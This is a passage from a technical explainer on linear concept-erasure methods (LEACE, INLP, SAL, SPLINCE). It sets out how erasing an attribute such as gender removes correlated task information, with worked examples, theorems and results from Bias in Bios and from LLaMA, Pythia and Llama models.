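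Estimation error harms the erasure of gender more than it harms information about occupation. The error replaces part of the gender direction with a random one, and in hundreds of dimensions a random direction rarely lines up with the difference between occupations. Gender and occupation can also be associated by chance in a sample, which adds a small between part to C. In a balanced sample of 1,000 biographies, half of them about nurses, the shares of women in the two occupations would typically differ by about 0.03, compared with 0.6 in the worked example.

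### Overlap without association

Collateral removal can come from an association between two attributes in the data, or from overlap in the network, which means that the directions the network uses for the two attributes are not perpendicular. In the worked example the directions were perpendicular, so the association caused all of the collateral removal. Overlap can cause it even when the attributes are not associated.

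In *Hidden not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri demonstrate this with a small autoencoder that compresses its input into four numbers and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features, each present independently with probability 0.1. The researchers fixed the compression so that two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same axis. They then fitted LEACE to labels recording whether B was present, and applied it to 30 such networks.

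Before the erasure, B's output ranked inputs with B above inputs without it 85% of the time. Afterwards, as intended, it did so only 50% of the time, the level of chance. But A's mean squared reconstruction error also rose, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Always outputting zero for A would give an error of about 0.041, so the network now reconstructed A slightly worse than if it had ignored the input.

Since A and B are independent, the between part of the covariance is zero. The within part points along the direction that A and B share, so deleting it removes A's entire contribution to the representation, and refitting can't restore any of it. The deletion also affected the other 14 features, because 16 features cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions, but their average error rose by only about 0.003.

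Balancing the data addresses only one of the two causes. If researchers fit the eraser in the worked example to a sample in which gender and occupation are independent, C becomes (0.5, 0) and the eraser leaves the occupation coordinate unchanged. In the original population, that coordinate would then still predict gender correctly 79% of the time. Balancing would not help the autoencoder, whose features were already independent. A network with more dimensions could keep A and B separate, but erasing one of two correlated attributes would still remove part of the other, as in the worked example.

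The two causes can also be linked, because an association during training can lead a network to use overlapping directions. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 autoencoders without fixing the compression, and varied how often A and B could appear together. Of the 240 networks trained with the two features appearing independently, 13 placed them in nearly opposite directions, compared with 116 of the 240 trained with the features never appearing together. Preventing the features from appearing together also made each slightly rarer, so co-occurrence was not the only difference between these groups.

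### The cost of keeping a nearby direction

If two directions overlap without coinciding, a linear map can delete one and keep the other exactly, but it has to stretch something else. Let v be a unit vector in the direction to delete, u a unit vector in the direction to keep, and θ the angle between them. An orthogonal projection that deletes v leaves only sin²θ of u's squared length. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map P with Pv = 0 and Pu = u must lengthen some vector by a factor of at least

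1 / sin θ

The vector u equals cos θ times v plus sin θ times s, where s is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The map P deletes the part along v and leaves u unchanged, so sin θ × Ps must equal u. Ps is therefore 1/sin θ times as long as s. This factor is 2 at 30 degrees, 11.5 at 5 degrees and 57 at 1 degree. When u and v point in the same or opposite directions, as in the autoencoder, no map can delete v and preserve u.

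They also bound what a compromise can achieve. If the map may shift u by a distance δ and leave v with a length of ε, while lengthening no vector by more than a factor K, then

δ + |cos θ| ε ≥ 1 − K sin θ

For example, when the two directions are 5 degrees apart, a map that at most doubles lengths must have an error of at least 0.83 on the left-hand side. The map damages the direction it was meant to keep, leaves some of the other in place, or does both.

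The same bound applies to the worked example, although the cause there is association. The deleted direction, (0.5, 0.3), is about 28 degrees from the difference between the mean nurse and the mean surgeon. Erasing gender while keeping that difference therefore requires lengthening some vectors by a factor of at least 2.1, and SPLINCE achieves this minimum. It restores the distance between the two means by stretching what is left after the deletion, and the noise grows by the same factor.

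## What repeated projection and adversarial training remove

LEACE, SAL and mean projection use averages to compute the direction they delete. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and adversarial training instead train a probe for the erased attribute and remove whatever the probe uses. This adds another source of collateral removal, because a probe for gender may use evidence about occupation even when it could predict gender perfectly without that evidence.

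### The INLP loop

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations. Let w be its weight vector, rescaled to length 1.
2. Delete the classifier's direction by replacing every representation x with x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the results. If it beats always guessing the larger class, return to step 2.

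Each new classifier's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the data no longer vary along those directions. Each round therefore removes one dimension when the label is binary. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on word counts, 150 on word vectors and 300 on BERT representations. They then refitted the occupation classifier on the projected representations.

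In the original picture of ten biographies, the loop can delete too much. If the first classifier uses only the vertical coordinate, occupation remains after the first round and still predicts gender for eight of the ten people. The second round therefore deletes occupation too, and all ten people end up at the same point. Mean projection deletes only one dimension and leaves nurses and surgeons on opposite sides of zero.

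Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of INLP's effects on the rest of the word embedding space came after the point where no linear classifier could recover the gender label.

### Two competing losses

In adversarial training, three parts learn together: an encoder that produces the representation, an occupation classifier and a gender probe. The probe minimizes its own loss, L(gender). The encoder and the occupation classifier minimize

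L(occupation) − λ L(gender)

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the encoder to make the probe fail, and λ sets how much this matters compared with predicting occupation. In practice, researchers insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the probe. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient passed back from the probe to the encoder.

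Ideally, adversarial training would remove gender from the representation and keep everything else useful for predicting occupation. This assumes that the probe's loss measures how much information about gender is present. If occupation helps predict gender, the encoder can raise the probe's loss by discarding information about occupation.

### Why a gender probe also uses occupation

If the gender cues in a representation are noisy, a probe can predict gender more accurately by using occupation as well. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use occupation even when this does not improve its accuracy. Translated to gender and occupation, they have three premises:

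1. The representation has separate coordinates for gender and occupation, and it stays fixed while the probe trains.
2. The gender coordinates alone allow a linear probe to classify everyone correctly.
3. Among the people closest to the boundary of the best gender-only probe, the occupation coordinates alone also predict gender correctly.

The proof concerns a max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, called the margin points. The margin is the distance from these points to the boundary. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly and training continues long enough.

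The third premise becomes true if the male nurse and the female surgeon in the picture have more explicit gender cues than the others, so that their vertical coordinates are −2.5 and 2.5 instead of −1 and 1. A probe that uses only the vertical coordinate then has a margin of 1. The points on the margin are the female nurses and the male surgeons, and among these points occupation predicts gender perfectly.

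Tilting the probe towards occupation moves the female nurses and male surgeons away from the boundary and brings the other two people, who started farther away, closer to it. The margin is largest, at 1.4, when all ten are equally far from the boundary, which happens with weights of 0.6 on occupation and 0.8 on gender. The original probe was already perfectly accurate, so the tilt increases only the margin.

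The general proof works the same way. Tilting the probe by a small angle φ subtracts about φ²/2 of the margin points' original distance from the boundary, but it also adds an amount proportional to φ. When φ is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss. The other points start farther away, so a small enough tilt cannot bring them inside the old margin.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the third premise is necessary when gender has only one coordinate. In the original picture, all ten people are equally close to the boundary, including the male nurse and the female surgeon. Occupation cannot classify them all correctly, so the max-margin probe does not use it.

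### What the first projection mixes

In the modified picture, the first round of INLP deletes the direction (0.6, 0.8), leaving only 0.8 times the occupation coordinate minus 0.6 times the gender coordinate.

An occupation classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate ignores gender. It gives every nurse a score of 1 before the projection, but afterwards it gives the female nurses 0.16 and the male nurse 1.84. The projection can also change the predicted occupation for a new biography with a weaker occupation cue. If two nurses both have an occupation coordinate of 0.5, and gender coordinates of 1 and −1, the woman now scores −0.16 and the man 0.8. The frozen classifier labels her a surgeon and him a nurse, although it would have given them the same score before the projection.

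Further projections cannot undo this, because a projection maps different points to the same point and no later map can separate them. Kumar and colleagues note that the first projection matrix has no inverse. A linear score can be recovered exactly only if its weights are perpendicular to the deleted direction. The score for occupation alone has weights (1, 0), which are not perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so it cannot be recovered exactly. In a larger representation, however, any evidence about occupation in directions perpendicular to the deleted one survives, so mixing need not destroy all of it.

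Kumar and colleagues also prove that each round shortens the vectors as long as it deletes a new direction in which they vary. They conclude that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the representation. In their experiments on real text, the vectors shrank, but not to zero. They suggest that the vectors also contained features unrelated to the erased attribute, which the probes did not identify for deletion.

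*Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses the shrinkage with a nonlinear probe. It uses the probe's gradient to move each representation towards the decision boundary, which does not reduce the number of dimensions. But the probe still determines what changes, so the mixing problem remains.

### The same problem in adversarial training

Kumar and colleagues analyze adversarial training with a trainable linear layer on top of a fixed representation. The occupation classifier uses only one number from this layer, so they treat the layer's output as a single score in the proof. An ideal layer would compute that score from the occupation coordinates alone.

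They prove that another layer, which also uses gender, can have a larger margin for occupation. The argument is the same as for the probe, but with the roles reversed, so gender has to separate the margin points of the occupation classifier. Both layers classify everyone's occupation correctly, so their scores have the same sign for every person. A gender probe that can only rescale the score therefore makes the same predictions from either layer. In the ten biographies, it would classify eight people correctly from either layer, so we can't use its accuracy to tell which layer uses gender.

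Under further, more demanding conditions, the layer that uses gender also achieves a lower combined loss, so training moves away from the ideal layer. The occupation and gender labels must agree at the occupation classifier's margin points. The gender coordinates must also be more informative about occupation at those points than about gender at the probe's own margin points, after an adjustment for the size of the probe's weight.

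### How strong the premises are

The first two premises make the probe's task easier than it is in practice, because real networks may not keep gender and occupation in separate coordinates, and gender cues are rarely perfect. Neither complication would stop INLP from removing occupation information, since overlapping directions also cause collateral removal and noisy gender cues make occupation more useful to a probe. Still, the theorem covers only perfectly separable data, a max-margin probe and a fixed representation. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the last of these as a limitation.

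The third premise is easy to satisfy in hundreds of dimensions, though it looks like the most restrictive one in the original picture, where a single female surgeon with ordinary gender cues is enough to break it. There are usually few margin points, and if there are fewer of them than occupation coordinates, some linear score can almost always assign them any labels. The probe would then give occupation some weight even if the two attributes were independent.

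The theorem's main gap is that it proves the weight on occupation is not zero but gives no lower bound on its size. A tiny weight would do little harm, so experiments are needed to determine whether the damage is serious and whether it grows with the association.

### Erasing an attribute that a classifier never used

Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute to erase |
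|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words, such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | Author's race, inferred from wording and location |
| Synthetic-Text | Whether a text contains number words | Length of the text |

The experiments resampled the data to vary κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the erased attribute's label agree. The two labels are unassociated at κ = 0.5 and identical at κ = 1. The experiments on the three real datasets used representations from the language models RoBERTa and BERT.

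The INLP experiments started with a "clean" task classifier, trained on examples that all had the same value of the attribute. On MultiNLI, for instance, the training set contained only sentence pairs without negation words. Negation could not help the classifier during training, so removing it afterwards should have made no difference. The classifier was then frozen, and INLP was run on data with different values of κ.

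On the synthetic texts, task accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and fell faster when the association was stronger. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every value of κ except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy ended below 60% whenever there was an association.

Refitting the task classifier after every round reduced the damage, but accuracy still dropped by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. Ravfogel and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2020, when they erased race from representations of tweets and refitted the last layer of a sentiment classifier. When race and sentiment were not associated, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. The classifier presumably owed some of its 84% to race, but losing that advantage should have lowered its accuracy only to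 about 75%.

Stopping INLP early causes a different problem. Kumar and colleagues used synthetic texts whose length could be changed without affecting the correct answer. With κ = 0.8, they stopped INLP when task accuracy first dropped. Changing a text's length then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, or about 10 with refitting, although the original classifier had not used length. The first rounds had mixed length into the features the classifier used, just as the first projection mixes gender into occupation in the modified picture.

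### The spuriousness score

Researchers usually cannot change an attribute in real text so neatly. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure reliance on it through the minority group, meaning the examples that go against the association. For the biographies, these are the male nurses and female surgeons. The spuriousness score of a classifier f is

ψ(f) = |1 − (accuracy of f on the minority) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the minority)|

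If a clean classifier, one that ignores the attribute, classifies 80% of the minority correctly and f classifies 60% correctly, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means that f does as well on the minority as the clean classifier. Swapping the two labels gives a score for probes, and during INLP on the synthetic texts the probes' scores came close to 1. The probes were predicting length largely from the number words.

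For adversarial training on the synthetic texts, the spuriousness score correlated well with the direct test of changing the length (0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise). But the score can miss dependence that erasure creates. In the earlier worked example with noise, erasing gender raised accuracy on the minority from 97.7% to 99.7%, while accuracy on the majority, who fit the association, fell to 75.4%. The score would be only 0.02 because it leaves out accuracy on the majority.

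On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. None of the values of λ that Kumar and colleagues tried brought the score to zero. On MultiNLI and the synthetic texts, adversarial training also made an initially clean classifier more dependent on the attribute.

The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI settled near κ, well above chance. This doesn't show whether negation was removed, because a probe could also predict negation with accuracy κ from a representation that had lost negation but kept the task, since the two are correlated. Elazar and Goldberg found that an attribute can still be recoverable even when the probe's accuracy is at chance during training.

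### What this does to amnesic probing

INLP can make a classifier fail even if the classifier never used the erased property. This is a problem for *Amnesic Probing*, which treats a fall in accuracy after erasure as evidence that the model used the property. By this reasoning, a classifier that never used negation would appear to depend on it.

Elazar and his coauthors anticipated part of this problem and added two controls. In the first, they delete as many random directions as the erasure removed. In the second, they give the network the correct label for the erased property and retrain the later layers. They take a recovery in accuracy as evidence that the loss of the property explains the damage.

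The table shows how accurately BERT predicted words from its final layer when the input included the original word. Without any edit, its accuracy was about 94%.

| Erased property | Directions deleted | Random deletion | INLP | INLP with labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
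| Type of name | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

The first row is hard to interpret because INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random ones reduced accuracy almost as much. Restoring the labels also did not fully recover accuracy, which the researchers attribute partly to the number of deleted directions. For coarse parts of speech, both controls support the conclusion that BERT uses the property. Retraining with the labels raised accuracy by three or four points even when nothing had been erased, which explains why some results exceed 94%.

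But the second control cannot rule out mixing. In the worked example with noise, a classifier that used only the occupation coordinate fell from 97.7% to 80.2% accuracy after gender was erased. The erasure leaves occupation minus 0.6 times gender, plus noise. A classifier retrained with the gender label can cancel the gender term, and its accuracy recovers to 96.7%. This recovery would look like evidence that the original classifier relied on gender, although it used only occupation.

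Negative results are more reliable than positive ones. Erasing phrase boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy, so neither the boundaries nor anything INLP deleted with them mattered much to the final prediction. For positive results, the researchers urge caution about causal conclusions because probes may use features that merely correlate with a property.

### What LEACE's smaller edit fixes

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues' results as evidence that INLP causes "needless" collateral damage. They also ran a part-of-speech test, editing one layer at a time, in which INLP deleted 360 of BERT's dimensions and LEACE deleted only 17.

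The choice of eraser changed the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Since INLP had removed almost half of BERT's dimensions, Belrose and colleagues argue that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports three comparisons that favor these two methods over INLP. In two of them, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than INLP did, so INLP provided no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. In all three comparisons, main-task performance also recovered better with these two methods when the labels were restored.

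These results address excess dimensions but not a mixed first direction, because LEACE deletes the direction of C, which also tilts towards occupation when the attributes are associated. In the modified picture, LEACE changes the female nurses' occupation coordinate from 1 to 0.4 and the male nurse's to 1.6. This distortion is smaller than after one round of INLP, which gives 0.16 and 1.84, but a frozen classifier that ignored gender still becomes dependent on it. Kumar and colleagues propose that any removal method should at least not make a clean classifier use the erased attribute, and LEACE fails this test here.

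Kumar and colleagues' experiments on real text include an even harder case for LEACE. With κ = 0.5, probes on the clean classifiers' representations predicted the erased attribute correctly only about half the time, so these representations contained almost no linear information about it. When the labels are associated, C therefore consists almost entirely of its between part, the difference between the task groups' mean representations. LEACE would have to delete this difference, which would leave a linear classifier almost no information for predicting the task. Much of the damage that INLP did in these experiments was therefore necessary for linear guardedness. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* cites this work as evidence about linear erasure in general, not just INLP.

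*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests directly for side effects of erasure with LEACE. It uses pairs of inputs that differ only in a property such as negation, and measures how much closer together their representations move after erasure. At layer 11 of BERT, erasing negation reduced the distance by about 10%, while random edits of matching size had almost no effect. The paper also uses five behavioral tasks to check whether the effects were specific to the erased property, and 8 of the 11 checks passed. Checks like these can detect collateral removal only if they include a task that depends on a correlated attribute. For negation, recognizing contradictions in MultiNLI would be such a task.

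## How much occupation and task information is lost

Erasure can lower task accuracy both by removing information besides the target concept (collateral removal) and by taking away a shortcut, such as guessing people's occupations from their gender. Researchers have to separate these two effects to measure collateral removal.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose a network records everyone's gender exactly and nothing else. If gender and occupation agree for 80% of people, a classifier can use gender to predict occupation with 80% accuracy. Erasing gender reduces this to 50%, even though the network contained no other information about occupation.

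A balanced test set avoids this problem. Researchers fit the eraser and the classifier to data with the original association, but test them on equal numbers of women and men from each occupation. Gender alone then predicts occupation with 50% accuracy, so losing the shortcut doesn't lower test accuracy.

Even on a balanced test set, an average can hide large losses for some people. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups defined by combinations of the two attributes, such as female nurses. The table applies several measures to the earlier worked example with noise. The original classifier uses only the occupation coordinate, so all of its loss comes from collateral removal.

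| Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original association | 97.7% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 97.7% | 87.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| TPR of female nurses minus TPR of male nurses | 0 points | −24 points |

Accuracy falls less on the balanced test set because it contains more male nurses and female surgeons, whose occupations the classifier predicts almost perfectly after erasure.

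The last row is a TPR gap, which measures fairness rather than information. For occupation y, it is

GAP(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

Papers on *Bias in Bios* usually combine the 28 gaps by taking their root mean square, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out, and rare occupations such as rapper count as much as common ones such as professor. A gap can shrink because the classifier gets worse for the group it used to favor, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the classifier has kept its evidence about occupation. In the worked example, erasure creates a gap where there was none.

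Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the loss without choosing a threshold. They score an attribute by how much a fitted probe reduces the loss compared with the best constant guess. If m is this score for occupation, the interference of gender with occupation is

1 − (m after erasing gender) / (m before)

In the worked example, erasing gender lowers m from 0.82 to 0.42 for a linear probe with squared error. The interference is therefore 0.49, which means that erasure removes about half of what the probe could explain about occupation.

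Deleting a random subspace with the same number of dimensions is a weak control, because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually contains little of the variance, while a fitted direction may contain a lot. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* uses a stricter control by matching the random edit to the real one by energy, roughly the squared size of the change.

Another kind of control is an attribute that the eraser should leave alone, preferably one correlated with the target. Representations contain many such attributes (Avitan, 2026, *MANCE*). The control task must also be hard enough for damage to show. In one of the failed checks in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, BERT had to fill in words such as "not" and "never", which it already did with 96.3% accuracy.

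### Gender erasure in Bias in Bios from 2020 to 2023

The table shows how three generations of erasers affected occupation prediction, using results from papers published in 2020, 2022 and 2023. All the results are for BERT without fine-tuning on occupations, except where noted in the first column.

| Eraser | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
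| INLP, word counts (2020) | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| INLP, word vectors (2020) | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| INLP, 300 classifiers (2020) | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| INLP, 100 directions (2022) | 79.1% | 71.9% | 0.145 | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions (2022) | 79.1% | 77.3% | 0.145 | 0.102 |
| R-LACE, one direction (2022) | 79.1% | 78.9% | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| LEACE, without refitting (2023) | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
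| LEACE, with refitting (2023) | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

In the 2020 experiments, INLP roughly halved the TPR gap for BERT but lowered accuracy by almost six points. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation. These classifiers couldn't use differences between occupations to predict gender, so the association between gender and occupation is unlikely to explain much of the loss. Deleting up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions is a more likely cause.

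In the word-count version, INLP changed the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" the most, but some other words whose weights changed a lot seemed unrelated to gender. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Since a projection can't add information, the refitted classifier must have generalized better than the original.

INLP also weakened the correlation between a classifier's TPR gap for an occupation and that occupation's share of women, from 0.90 to 0.43 for word vectors. De-Arteaga and colleagues had lowered it only to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns from the text.

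Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced gender prediction accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the level of always guessing the larger group, and lowered occupation accuracy by only 0.3 points. INLP's larger loss of occupation accuracy can't be due only to the number of directions it removes, because when both methods removed 100 directions, accuracy fell by 1.9 points with R-LACE and 7.2 with INLP.

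When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE in 2023, the TPR gap fell by more than half and accuracy fell by two points. Refitting the occupation classifier recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. Gender remains predictable within occupations after erasure, so a refitted classifier can learn to use it again.

The unedited gaps range from 0.145 to 0.198, so relative changes are safer to compare than absolute ones. With refitting, one-direction R-LACE reduced the gap by 25% and LEACE by 20%. The 58% reduction from LEACE without refitting therefore reflects the frozen classifier as much as the eraser.

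After BERT was further trained on occupations, erasing gender had little effect on its accuracy or its TPR gap. In Ravfogel and colleagues' 2022 experiments, one-direction R-LACE left accuracy at 85.1% and reduced the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. Adversarial training gave gaps of 0.124 and 0.128, and new classifiers could still predict gender with over 99% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the link between how well gender can be predicted and the TPR gap is not clear-cut.

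*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) again used all 28 occupations. Without refitting, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1% with LEACE and to 78.4% with SAL. The TPR gap fell from 14.2 points to 12.1 with LEACE and 13.3 with SAL. With refitting, the erasers' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable.

### What an average over 28 occupations hides

Almost a third of the biographies describe professors, so overall accuracy depends heavily on them. Rappers make up only 0.35%, so a classifier could stop recognizing them altogether and lose at most 0.35 points of accuracy. Nurses make up about 4.8%, so the two-point drop in accuracy that LEACE caused in 2023 could, in principle, come entirely from failing to recognize about two in every five nurses.

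The losses are probably uneven across occupations. Nurses have a much larger weight than professors in the deleted direction, so erasing gender disturbs the evidence that someone is a nurse more directly than the evidence that they are a professor, but the average loss mostly reflects professors.

Averaging the accuracy of each occupation gives small occupations more influence than they have on overall accuracy. Holstege and colleagues found that this average was 65.5% before erasure, compared with an overall accuracy of 81.3%. LEACE without refitting lowered the average by 0.4 points. Even with so small a drop, one occupation could have lost 12 points if the other 27 had not changed. Neither the average nor the overall accuracy would show that the loss fell mainly on female nurses or male surgeons, as it does in the worked example.

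Refitting can also make the comparison misleading. When Holstege and colleagues retrained the last layer without erasing anything, the average over occupations rose from 65.5% to 72.9%. After LEACE and retraining, it was 72.7%. Retraining explains the whole seven-point gain over the original classifier, but without the retraining-only result, erasure would appear to have improved recognition of the smaller occupations.

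### Part-of-speech erasure in language models

Language models provide a test in which nobody refits the later layers. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the LLaMA and Pythia models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. It works as follows:

1. Collect the representations at the first layer and fit an eraser to their part-of-speech tags.
2. Apply the eraser and run the layer on the edited representations.
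3. Fit a new eraser to the representations that reach the next layer, and repeat until the last layer.

Fitting the erasers in sequence matters because each edit changes the input to all later layers, and erasers fitted to the original model could fail on the changed inputs. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and another four million to test the models. A separate program supplied the tags.

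The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text. One extra bit per byte means that the model assigns, on average, half as much probability to each byte. The last row shows the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
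| Random deletion | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

LEACE added about one bit to LLaMA 7B's loss, and SAL added about 2.5 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

SAL clearly does more damage than LEACE, but it does not necessarily destroy more information, because both methods delete the same directions at the first edited layer. LEACE sets the deleted component to its average value, while SAL, which has no constant term, sets it to zero. Zero may be far from the values the later layers received in training, so much of the extra damage may come from giving these frozen layers unfamiliar inputs.

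LEACE has the same problem to a lesser degree. After LEACE, the two largest Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information could still use those frequencies, so some other part of the computation must have failed. The increase in loss therefore reflects more than how much the models rely on parts of speech.

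Part of speech is also associated with much else in a text, including the identity of the word. The random control can't show how much of this information LEACE removed. Belrose and colleagues recommend testing much narrower concepts and checking whether the models' behavior changes as expected.

### How SPLINCE preserves task covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an earlier version of their paper) to reduce the damage to a chosen task while keeping linear guardedness. Earlier attempts to protect task information did not keep exact guardedness.

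Let C be the covariance between the representation and the gender label, as before, and let D be its covariance with the occupation label. SPLINCE looks for the matrix P that moves the representations least, on average, while satisfying two constraints:

PC = 0

PD = D

The first is the kernel constraint, which LEACE also satisfies. The second is the range constraint, which keeps the covariance with occupation unchanged because the representation is meant for predicting occupation.

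SPLINCE first centers and whitens the data, as LEACE does. It then writes each whitened vector as a sum of three components: one along the whitened C, one along the whitened D, and a remainder perpendicular to both. It drops the component along C, keeps the other two, and reverses the whitening.

This is an oblique projection, because the components along C and D need not be perpendicular. LEACE instead projects perpendicularly in the whitened space, so it also removes the part of D that lies along C.

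SPLINCE and LEACE are identical only if C and D are perpendicular after whitening, which means that the best least-squares predictions of gender and occupation from the representation are uncorrelated. C and D can be perpendicular in the original coordinates without meeting this condition.

The constraints contradict each other if C and D point along the same line, because P can't both delete a direction and leave it unchanged. With several classes, they contradict each other whenever the column spaces of C and D share a direction.

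The covariance formula shows that, with two occupations, D and the between part of C are both proportional to the difference between the mean representations of nurses and surgeons. SPLINCE is therefore possible only if the within part of C points in a different direction. SPLINCE is impossible for the earlier network that encoded only occupation and biography length, and nearly impossible for the clean representations in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

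### Varying the association between gender and professors

To test SPLINCE, Holstege and colleagues drew samples from *Bias in Bios* in which half of the people were professors. In the least associated sample, men and women were equally likely to be professors. In the most associated one, 90% of the men and 10% of the women were. For each sample, the researchers did the following:

1. Train BERT to recognize professors, using 75,000 biographies.
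2. Erase gender from its last layer with SPLINCE, LEACE or SAL.
3. Refit the professor classifier with a penalty on large weights.
4. Test it on 25,000 biographies in which gender and being a professor were unassociated.

As the association grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed the other erasers in both average and worst-group accuracy. The same happened when the researchers erased information about which language online comments were written in and predicted whether the comments were toxic. In the version of that dataset with the strongest association between language and toxicity, 90% of the English comments were toxic, compared with about 10% of the German and French ones.

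SPLINCE has to stretch the representations a great deal when the association is this strong. In the biographies with the strongest association, SAL kept only 0.1% of the squared length of D, so C and D were about two degrees apart. By the bound from *Hidden not Deleted*, a map that deletes one and preserves the other must lengthen some vectors roughly 30-fold.

Holstege and colleagues showed this effect in photographs of faces. They chose 10,000 pictures in which smiling and wearing glasses were strongly associated, then used SPLINCE to erase smiling from the raw pixels while preserving the pixels' covariance with glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. It preserved the covariance by exaggerating the difference that remained between the two groups.

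Stretching doesn't add information about the task, and SPLINCE lost its advantage as the researchers weakened the penalty on large weights. Rescaling the erased representations might therefore work about as well as SPLINCE.

The strong association in these samples also explains why the results differ so much from those for all 28 occupations, where SPLINCE had no clear advantage after refitting. The loss also depends on the association between attributes in images, where He and colleagues could predict the loss from LEACE across 85 pairs of facial attributes using statistics computed before erasure.

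### Stereotyped and factual gender in Llama models

A language model's last layer usually stays frozen after an edit, so the choice of range matters more. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on prompts such as "The plumber wanted that", using 320 occupations. Each occupation had one score for its stereotypical association with men and another for factual gender. "Waiter" has a high factual score and "waitress" a low one, while "plumber" has a high stereotype score.

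The goal was to erase stereotypes while preserving factual gender. The researchers fitted the erasers to 219 occupations and tested them on the other 101, choosing test prompts so that the stereotype and factual gender scores were uncorrelated. For each prompt, they compared the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" as the next word.

The table shows how much a one-unit rise in a score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means the score has no effect.

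| Model | Edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| | SAL | 0.84 | 4.81 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

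All three erasers removed most of the effect of stereotypes. SAL and LEACE also weakened the effect of factual gender, which is collateral removal. SPLINCE preserved more of that effect, but in both Llama 2 models it raised the effect well above its original level.

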